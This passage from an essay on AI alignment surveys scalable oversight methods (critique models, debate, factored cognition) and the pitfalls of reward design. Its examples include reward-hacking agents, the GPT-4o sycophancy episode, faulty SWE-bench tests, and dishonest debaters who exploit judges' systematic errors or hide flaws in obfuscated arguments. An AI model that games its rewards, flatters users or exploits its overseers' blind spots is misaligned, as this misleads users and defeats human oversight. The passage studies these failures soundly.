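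Turner admits that training might instil values nobody wanted. If raters reward flattery, training strengthens flattery, whether or not the model's goal is to win their approval. The dog trainer can use crude rewards because he can easily see whether the dog ends up standing. So if Turner is right, people can specify rewards less precisely, but they still have to check what the training produced. His argument also offers no protection when developers use best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the model's goals.

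The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in their essay "AI is easy to control", where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes and answers several of their arguments. Belrose and Pope argue that developers can inspect and alter every number in a neural network, and can calculate which changes would make a desired behaviour more likely. Parents can do neither with a child's brain, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Developers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment without limit. Belrose and Pope also expect training to remove secret plans, because reusing the circuitry behind them could improve the model's performance.

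Byrnes replies that people can see the numbers without understanding them. It might take decades to explain why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana", whereas an aircraft's designers could quickly explain most oddities in how it flies. Byrnes also expects the most powerful future systems to work differently from language models and to keep learning as they think, so nobody could repeat an experiment under the same conditions. For systems like today's, Byrnes finds many of both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

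Nate Soares of MIRI objects in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that a system may easily predict what people want without caring about it, and that the difference may appear only when its abilities or circumstances change. A simpler limit of Belrose and Pope's argument is that better control over training helps developers get the behaviour they reward, but doesn't tell them whether they rewarded the right behaviour. The training algorithm will remove a secret plan only if doing so improves the score.

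### When repeated correction works

Much of this optimism depends on having more than one attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because further speculative alignment work seemed pointless, writes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK" (Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, 2026). Garriga-Alonso reasons that models improve gradually and are expensive to train, so no single new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take control. In a comment on an essay by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025), Garriga-Alonso adds that today's well-behaved models can help monitor the next generation.

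Repeated correction can make up for a lot of weakness in the supervisor. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and in each round people find and fix only 30% of those that remain. After ten rounds about 3 are left, because 0.7^10 is roughly 0.028. This assumes that the fixes don't introduce new faults or train the system to hide old ones.

If 5 of the 100 faults never show up in anything that people look at, ten rounds will leave about 3 visible faults and all 5 hidden ones. The system is much better than it was, but most of its remaining faults are now hidden from its supervisors. Further rounds won't remove those hidden faults, even though test results will keep improving.

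Anyone who read the records could see the password guessing in Claude's training, but other faults take years to appear. One reader of Wentworth's post mentions hydrogenated vegetable oil among the products whose defects became known only after they were on the market. Leike describes a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug but can't explain how the drug works. Human trials would reveal side effects that appear quickly but not those that develop very slowly, and by the time doctors noticed the slow ones, many people might have taken the drug.

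Grace argues that the outcome depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Leike also worries about speed, because AI systems are starting to automate AI research, which may leave little time to learn how to align much more capable systems. Leike expects that once people no longer understand what a model is doing, improving it will feel like raising the score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and regards it as unsolved.

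## The view that weak judges can be helped to judge well

Other researchers agree that unaided people judge difficult work badly, but think that a good procedure could still get reliable verdicts from them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare such a procedure to a law court, where experts explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about the subject. This view is compatible with much of the pessimists' case, which Irving also helped to make. But its holders think no one has to judge all of a system's work, because a procedure may reduce it to questions that people can answer.

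Suppose an AI system has written a payroll program of 10,000 lines with one hidden bug. The program relies on an outdated date library, which gives February 28 days even in leap years, so some staff lose a day's pay. The reviewer can read code but has no time to study the whole program, and can't run it until it goes live.

### Critique and debate

The simplest help is a second model that reads the program and comments on suspicious passages. If it warns that line 6,214 miscounts the days in February 2028, the reviewer can go straight to that line.

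*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained such a model, CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT on their ratings. Contractors may not notice what a critique of unaltered code has left out, but they know that a good critique should mention a bug they planted.

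The reviewer still has to decide which comments are right. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques tended to include more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some but less often added their own. If the critic misses the leap-year bug, the reviewer may well miss it too.

In debate, one model defends the program and another criticizes it. Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each model is trained to win as often as possible.

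Suppose one model, Alice, argues that the payroll program is correct, and the other, Bob, says it miscounts the days in February 2028. Alice replies that the program uses a standard date library whose documentation says it handles leap years. Bob answers that the company's server has an older version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over code that narrows in much the same way.

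The judge has to get that last narrow question right and must not decide too early, because the program may look fine after Alice cites the documentation. In the original proposal, the debate therefore ends when one side gives up, not when the judge feels sure. The judge also has to follow the unfamiliar rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however convincing the others were.

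### Dividing up the work

A person could instead split the program into pieces. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a human breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. If the payroll program consisted of 200 functions of 50 lines each, reviewers could compare each function with a description of what it should do, and someone else could check that functions matching those descriptions would pay people correctly. In a related proposal called amplification, models learn to do the small tasks and then help people with larger ones.

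People must choose the pieces well and combine the answers, work that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assigns to the human at first. If one function numbers the months from 0 to 11 and another expects 1 to 12, both may match their descriptions while the program pays people for the wrong month. Small errors also add up. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of sound functions, a flawless program of 200 functions has only a 13% chance of passing without a false alarm. When the pieces are research evidence rather than functions, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing procedures have no good way to combine findings that share a weakness.

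Some questions need more kinds of expertise than any single expert has. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that experts can often still rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be able to say that an illness isn't cardiovascular without knowing what it is.

Suppose a model has to determine whether the payroll bug is in the code for dates, tax, the database or bank transfers. The procedure is to pick one of four specialists at random and ask whether the bug is in that specialist's part. A "yes" gives the right answer, while a "no" rules out one option.

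A single "no" says little about whether the model was right, but many of them can show how often it is right. Developers repeat the procedure on many programs and, wherever a specialist answered "no", record whether the model had named the part that the specialist ruled out. If q is the share of these cases in which it had not, and K is the number of options, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

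With four options and q at 90%, the model's estimated accuracy is 70%. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the wrong option that the specialist rejected in about a third of those cases, or 10% of all cases. At this accuracy, developers need about 386 "no" answers to estimate accuracy as precisely as they could with 100 known correct answers.

The experts need to be right about their own fields. If the date specialist forgets about leap years and rules out the date code, a model that correctly blames the date code will count as wrong. Yin and colleagues also use these estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, so a mistake shared by the date specialists would lead them to favour designs that give the wrong answer.

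### Why a short debate might be enough

Debate has the most developed theory of the four procedures. The theory rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

A complete case for or against the payroll program might contain thousands of points and replies. Irving and colleagues picture them as a branching tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. Bob will raise the most damaging objection he can find, so if Alice can answer it, she could probably have answered the others. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge the moves in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end, which is evidence of whose moves were better.

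A debate can be short even when it is about a long calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how much a program will pay out, and calculating the amount takes a billion steps. Alice states the result and the state of the calculation halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

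Computer scientists model a judge working alone as able to answer only questions that are quick to solve. Seeing a proposed answer lets the judge also handle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as the wedding seating plan. Each further reply lets the judge handle harder questions. With enough rounds, perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

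Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of the calculation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. If there are s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The first log₂(s) bits identify the step that Bob disputes, and the other three are its result and its two inputs. For a billion steps the total is about 33 bits, and doubling the length adds only one more.

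These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes the final check correctly. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and leave whether debate works with people to be tested by experiment. Real models may also be unable to write out every step of an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form an AI system can follow but impossibly long in a form a person can check.

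### Errors that debaters can exploit

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their concern, as in RLHF, is the judge's systematic errors rather than random ones, because debaters can learn to exploit systematic errors.

In a small 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues used debate to help a weak judge, an image-recognition program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns choosing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the rules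 stopped the honest debater from revealing blank pixels where an 8 would have had a line.

A low error rate therefore isn't enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the AI Security Institute, considers a judge who gets a small share of questions wrong, when nobody knows which ones. If the judge is wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask about code, trained debaters might steer nearly every debate towards that 1%, and the judge would then usually be wrong.

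The post's partial remedy is to let Bob overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any set of answers that small. A commenter objects that the questions relevant to any one argument may make up far less than 1% of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them and defeat true claims as well. Another asks how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no ground truth. A reply suggests raising Bob's limit until the method stops being useful, then lowering it slightly. That would keep debate useful, but it wouldn't show that the judge's errors are rare enough.

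People may also believe what they already wanted to believe, whatever the debaters say. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging skill, the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, rather than the judge's, but they don't claim to know whether people are above that threshold. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of their safety argument to secure.

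### Flaws that neither debater can find

The honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they ran debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

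For example, a fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors, and there may be no practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

Alice could defend the payroll program in the same way, with a thousand claims about its parts. If one is false and the judge checks 20 at random, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important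 decisions have no such argument, partly because experts often rely on intuitions they can't break down into steps. They expect the same problem to limit amplification.

In a 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve it by changing Bob's task. In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw in one of ten parts and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice gains little by disputing his estimates, because she can't tell which one is badly wrong. The paper proves that Bob can counter dishonest arguments using computing power comparable to Alice's.

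The drawback is that Bob can also defeat correct arguments that depend delicately on many uncertain claims. Alice needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion rarely changes when its parts become slightly less certain. For instance, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. For the payroll program, Alice might supply many overlapping tests so that doubts about any one of them matter little. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three of its authors later corrected the definition.

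A human judge still decides the last round, so the new rules don't protect a judge whose errors a debater can exploit. Buhl and colleagues add that a debater could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. They think their overall safety argument is not yet strong.

### Simulated overseers in a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests which flaws in an overseer an oversight procedure can compensate for. The researchers simulated human overseers with short programs, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each one.

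The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames, with six good words and four bad ones. A language model gave a one-word clue. A guessing program then picked the words most similar to the clue, one at a time, until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words it had picked. The language model was trained on an overseer's judgements of its clues.

One overseer had no flaws. A "lazy" one ignored two of the good words, and a "negligent" one ignored two of the bad words. A "biased" one considered every word but judged two of the bad ones to be only half as similar to the clue as they were.

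Each overseer scored clues in three setups. In the first, it worked without help. In the second, the model listed the words it was aiming for, so the overseer only had to check those. In the third, a critic also pointed out bad words that the guesser would pick before one of the listed words. In some runs, the researchers made the test harder by rewarding the model for clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless one would.

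The table gives the average true score over 4,096 games. Where there are two figures, the second comes from the harder test.

| Overseer | Alone | With a list of target words | With a list and a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

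Working alone on the harder test, the negligent overseer believed the clues were earning 4.00 points when they were earning 1.73. With a critic, it did exactly as well as the flawless overseer, because the critic searched for dangerous words, including those the overseer would have skipped. The researchers acknowledge that this result followed directly from how they wrote the programs. The critic also reduced the flawless overseer's work from about nine comparisons per clue to about two, although training took more computing.

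One reader noted that critics in this game can't make persuasive but misleading objections, because the best objection is always the bad word that really would end the guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a critic misleads the judge.

Neither form of help corrected the bias. With a critic, the biased overseer was right 72% of the time, and 65% on the harder test, compared with 91% for the other overseers. The critic could point to the right word, but the overseer still misjudged how similar it was to the clue. The researchers suggest that sharing the work among several people might help if their biases differ. If people share the same bias, the procedure would have to give the model an incentive to correct it, which the researchers call "a tall order".

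## Can people put what they want into rewards, rules and tests?

People who train children, dogs or AI systems often reward them for doing well. Whether the reward conveys what the trainer wants depends on how the learner uses it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that most people give rewards in a way that suits one kind of learner and badly misleads another.

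### Rewards as payments and rewards as messages

Suppose a two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him sweets. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded it. Ho and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of each kind of learner.

The reward maximiser treats feedback as a payment and tries to earn as much as it can over time. It values a course of action at

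reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms pursue this total.

The signal reader treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It starts with a list of behaviours the teacher might have in mind and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a behaviour ∝ probability of this feedback if the teacher wants that behaviour × old probability

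where ∝ means "is proportional to". A reward for stepping left makes every behaviour that includes that step more probable. The signal reader then does whatever is most likely to be correct. It has no reason to repeat a step just to collect the reward again.

If the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both learners end up doing the same thing. They can differ when a task has several steps and the learner can go back. Imagine a dog three steps from its house. The owner gives it a biscuit, worth 1, for every step towards the house, and does nothing when it steps away. With a discount of 0.9, walking straight home earns

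1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and then the dog is indoors and the biscuits stop. Pacing back and forth over the first step earns a biscuit on every other move, for ever:

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

A learner that reads rewards as signals would go home, but one that maximises reward would stay outside to collect more. Ho and colleagues call a loop that yields a net gain in reward a positive reward cycle. They used these cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind, because a teacher who expected a reward maximiser would have good reason to avoid creating them.

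### How people trained virtual dogs

The experiments took place on a grid of nine tiles. A dog started in the bottom left corner, and the teacher wanted it to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid.

In the first experiment, each of 39 people watched 24 different dogs take a single step. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The 24 steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could add up the total reward or punishment a dog would get on any route.

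Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that gave the dog a net gain in points. One loop ran up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. It earned the dog 1.20 points on average, even though people usually punished the dog for entering the garden. The participants also seemed to know that a dog would accept some punishment to get more praise. When asked, 35 of them said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

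About two-fifths of the participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as one would for a signal reader. A similar number rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Perhaps they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Ho, Littman and colleagues noted in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the experiment, that only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser.

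Praise is a message, so the scale itself might have encouraged people to communicate. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical feedback, from a shock to a treat, and half could use only words. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created a profitable loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

A sensible trainer might start with generous rewards and withdraw them later. In the second set of experiments, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days". They believed they were teaching the dog, but it followed a script and improved whatever they did. After two perfect days, it walked the loop through the garden, and people still gave it an average of 0.67 points for the loop. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the dog walked the loop, and they gave it an average of 0.19 points, which was statistically indistinguishable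 from zero. These teachers reduced their rewards slowly and were still giving about 0.4 points for each correct step along the way, so other loops could still have earned the dog a net reward.

The third set of experiments is the most informative, because the learners responded to the feedback. It had 540 participants in three groups of 180. Each person trained one of six algorithms for ten days and was promised a bonus if the algorithm performed well. Four algorithms were reward maximisers and two were signal readers. Simulations had already shown that a teacher could train all six by giving a large reward at the house and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path.

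People taught the whole task to the learners that treated rewards as signals. The learners that maximised reward generally learned to stay on the path, but many then walked up and down it collecting rewards instead of going in. Algorithms that could plan ahead were particularly hard to train because they were better at finding ways to collect rewards repeatedly. This somewhat supports Turner's argument that a reward need not describe the goal exactly, as long as the learner isn't trying to maximise its total reward.

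Teachers hardly changed their feedback when it failed. Over the ten days, they cut their rewards for correct steps by roughly 0.01 to 0.03 points a day, and by no more for reward maximisers than for signal readers. In one group, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead. The results were much the same when the dog always made the move it rated best instead of sometimes trying a random one, and when a four-year-old boy replaced the dog.

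The teachers could probably see that something was wrong. In the second set of experiments, people's ratings of the dog's ability had closely followed its true ability, with a correlation of about 0.95. But the teachers may have seen that the dog kept turning back at the door without realising that their own biscuits were the cause.

These learners were virtual and had no goal besides the teacher's rewards, whereas a real dog might get tired of pacing. Ho and colleagues leave open whether children exploit their parents' rewards in this way, but they think children and dogs probably do treat praise as a message, since people manage to teach them. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work, which would make no sense if the praise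 were only a reward. On this account, people's ordinary way of teaching works well with other people but fails with a machine that maximises reward.

### Getting the dog indoors

The dog's owner could give the dog one biscuit, and only when it reaches the door. Pacing would then earn nothing, but a dog that starts by wandering about might take a long time to find the door. She could instead keep giving a biscuit for each step towards the door and punish the dog for stepping back, but she would have to choose the penalty carefully.

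A penalty of 0.6 is too small, though an owner who checked only the most obvious loop, pacing over the first step, would think it solved the problem. That loop now earns (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) / 0.19, or 2.42, which is less than the 2.71 for going home. But the dog can walk two steps and pace beside the door instead, which earns 1 + 0.9 × 2.42, or 3.18. The penalty has to exceed 0.71 before going indoors is the dog's best choice. If it is 1, pacing beside the door earns only 1.47.

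Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a more general solution. The designer gives every position a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pays a bonus for each move:

bonus = γ × Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

For the dog, let the potential be −3 at the start, −2 and −1 along the way, and 0 in the house. The three steps home then earn bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Stepping back costs 0.7 from the first position along the path and 0.8 from the second. Walking home earns a discounted total of

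1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3.00

and pacing over the first step for ever earns

(1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7) / 0.19 = 3.00

The totals are equal because the dog gains each potential on arriving somewhere and loses it on leaving, so only the potential of the starting position affects the total. The bonuses can guide the dog while it learns, but they can't make one route better than another. If the owner also gives a biscuit worth 1 for entering the house, walking home earns 3.81 in total and pacing still earns 3.00.

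For any task and any choice of potential, whatever behaviour is best with the bonuses is also best without them. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an earlier attempt, made without this guarantee, to teach a simulated agent to ride a bicycle. Its programmers rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

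The theorem protects a goal that the designer has already stated correctly. The owner still has to decide that being in the house is what matters, and the equivalent decision is much harder for many other tasks.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Good driving means reaching the destination without hitting anyone, breaking the law, wasting fuel or making the passengers ill. Someone who trains a car by reinforcement learning must combine these goals into a single number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers did this in 19 papers. These included every relevant paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten in detail and usually wrote to the researchers for information, because only one of the ten papers fully described its task.

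At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as good outcomes. Some rewarded the car for staying near the middle of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes. That penalty discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight included such hints about how to drive. None of the eight separated the hints from the actual goal or used a guarantee like the one potentials provide.

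Knox and colleagues then compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough detail for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

Suppose, for example, that a car earns one point per kilometre and loses three points for a crash. If it crashes 5 kilometres into a 10-kilometre trip, it ends with two points, while a car that stays parked has none. Raising the penalty to ten points puts the parked car ahead, but a car that crashes once every 11 kilometres, which is far too often, still scores better than the parked one because it gains 11 points for every ten it loses. At one point per kilometre, a designer who wants at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes has to set the penalty at 500,000 points.

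Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even distance for all nine reward functions and compared it with a rough estimate of how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between crashes. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than those drivers. Even under the most cautious one, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still break even. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply, but that doesn't explain the results for the other eight.

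Designers may have had a practical reason for keeping the penalty low. A car that is still learning crashes a lot, and a heavy penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the proper level as the car improves. The papers also mostly judged the trained systems by measures other than the reward, so a flawed reward function did not necessarily make anyone think a dangerous car was safe.

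Eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained a car, looked at how it drove and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes such as cars driving in circles, since the designers would have noticed those. But adjusting the reward until the car does well in the situations they have tried tells them little about how it will drive in others.

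### Experts who could try again

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a simple game. All 30 had studied or used reinforcement learning. More than half were PhD students, and most of the rest were master's students or undergraduates.

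The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 moves as possible. It has to eat constantly to stay fed, it can't eat while thirsty, and on each move it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of four conditions. The table compares the true goal with one participant's rewards.

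| Condition | True goal | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the participant's rewards will stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the rewards look reasonable. The participant gave the highest reward for being fed and not thirsty, the lowest for being hungry and thirsty, and more for having only drunk than for having only eaten. At the water, the agent is usually hungry but not thirsty, which earns 0.3 a move. If it goes off to eat, it will soon get thirsty and have to walk all the way back at −1 a move.

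Of the 30 participants, 25 chose rewards that encoded the true goal when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 did so when the food and water were in opposite corners, although the participants knew the positions would vary. The other 16 (53%) had specified a different task from the one they intended.

The main cause was the habit that Ho and colleagues had found among people training virtual dogs. About 83% of the participants ranked the conditions by how good each was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, even though they knew how the algorithms worked. All the algorithms on offer could have learned from the true goal, but 97% of participants added rewards for intermediate progress, which made their task harder. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a similar preference in a study with a lunar landing game, in which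 10 of 11 participants chose frequent rewards over rewards only for the final result.

Trying several versions didn't reliably help either. Participants tried about four reward functions each, and some discarded a better one than they submitted. One tried a version that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried more than one version and whose final choice worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

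Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the participants had tuned the reward to one algorithm and its settings. In separate simulations, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. A designer who sees an agent improve may therefore have found a reward that suits the current settings rather than one that expresses the goal better.

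The overfitting result is less serious than it sounds, because participants could win a bonus for the agent they submitted and had no reason to care how their rewards would work with other algorithms. The 53% is harder to dismiss, because those participants asked for the wrong thing in a game with only four numbers to set. Some would no doubt have found their mistakes if they'd had more than an hour.

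### Written rules

Developers of language models can also state what they want in words. OpenAI publishes a long document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has Claude's constitution. Words can express much more than four numbers can, but written rules can contradict each other or leave a case undecided.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from a list of more than 3,000 values and used AI to generate over 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. They put these requests to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and measured how much the answers differed in the values they favoured. The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

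Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same rules, the Model Spec, so their disagreements can't be explained by companies wanting different things. When these models disagreed strongly, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all of them to break the Model Spec. Some of its rules conflict. For example, it tells models to assume that users mean well, and also to withhold information that could help someone do serious harm. If a user asks how a particular poison escapes detection, a model can follow either rule and appear to break the other.

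Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Agreement between the judges was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about what a rule required. This is a problem for using written rules to score answers in training, because the score will depend partly on how the judge reads the rule.

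The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so 70,000 out of 300,000 doesn't measure how often rules fail in ordinary use. The judges were also models, and people might have agreed more. But the method helps whoever writes the rules find the gaps before users do. A developer can then decide which value should take priority, or at least learn that the question is unsettled.

Anthropic has moved towards explaining its wishes instead of listing them. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that gives reasons for most of its guidance and leaves more to Claude's judgement, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions. A model that understands the reason for a rule may handle a case its writers never thought of. But this approach makes it harder to tell whether an answer has broken the rules.

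### Faulty tests

A test seems to leave less room for interpretation, because a program either passes or fails. In SWE-bench, a widely used measure of coding ability, a model gets a real bug report from a public software project and has to fix the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix, not to judge other people's.

In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of these tasks. They reported that 61% had tests that might reject a valid solution and 38% had descriptions too vague to work from. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed this review and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

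In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second audit, which found many faults that the review had missed. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of OpenAI's models had not solved them consistently. At least six engineers looked at each task, and 59% of the 138 turned out to have serious faults. In some, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix, such as one using a function name that the description never mentioned. In others, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for the model, but even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. Because of these faults, and because models had seen some of the solutions in training, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one.

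Tests can also be too easy to pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and found 345 wrong solutions that had passed the original tests. Correcting the results changed about a quarter of the entries in the SWE-bench Verified rankings.

A faulty test in a benchmark only gives a misleading score. If developers use the same kind of test as a reward, the fault also affects what the model learns. A test that rejects good solutions trains the model to guess what the test's author had in mind, and one that accepts bad solutions rewards the model for producing them, as raters do when they approve wrong answers.

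The second audit is also evidence that careful people can overlook faults in a specification. Three professional reviewers had examined each task for OpenAI, and their only job was to look for bad tests. The faults became easier to find once a capable model kept failing, which gave engineers a reason to investigate.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised terrible ideas. It also encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

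OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this seemingly natural way of finding out what people want can reward flattery. OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check.

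Ho and colleagues' distinction fits this case well. A user who presses thumbs-up is usually sending a message, such as "thanks, that helped". Training treats that message as a reward, so the model learns to do whatever makes people press the button, including flattering them, which few of those users would have said they wanted.

OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, but it then trained the model on a reward that partly opposed this rule. Its checks before release did not reveal the conflict. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

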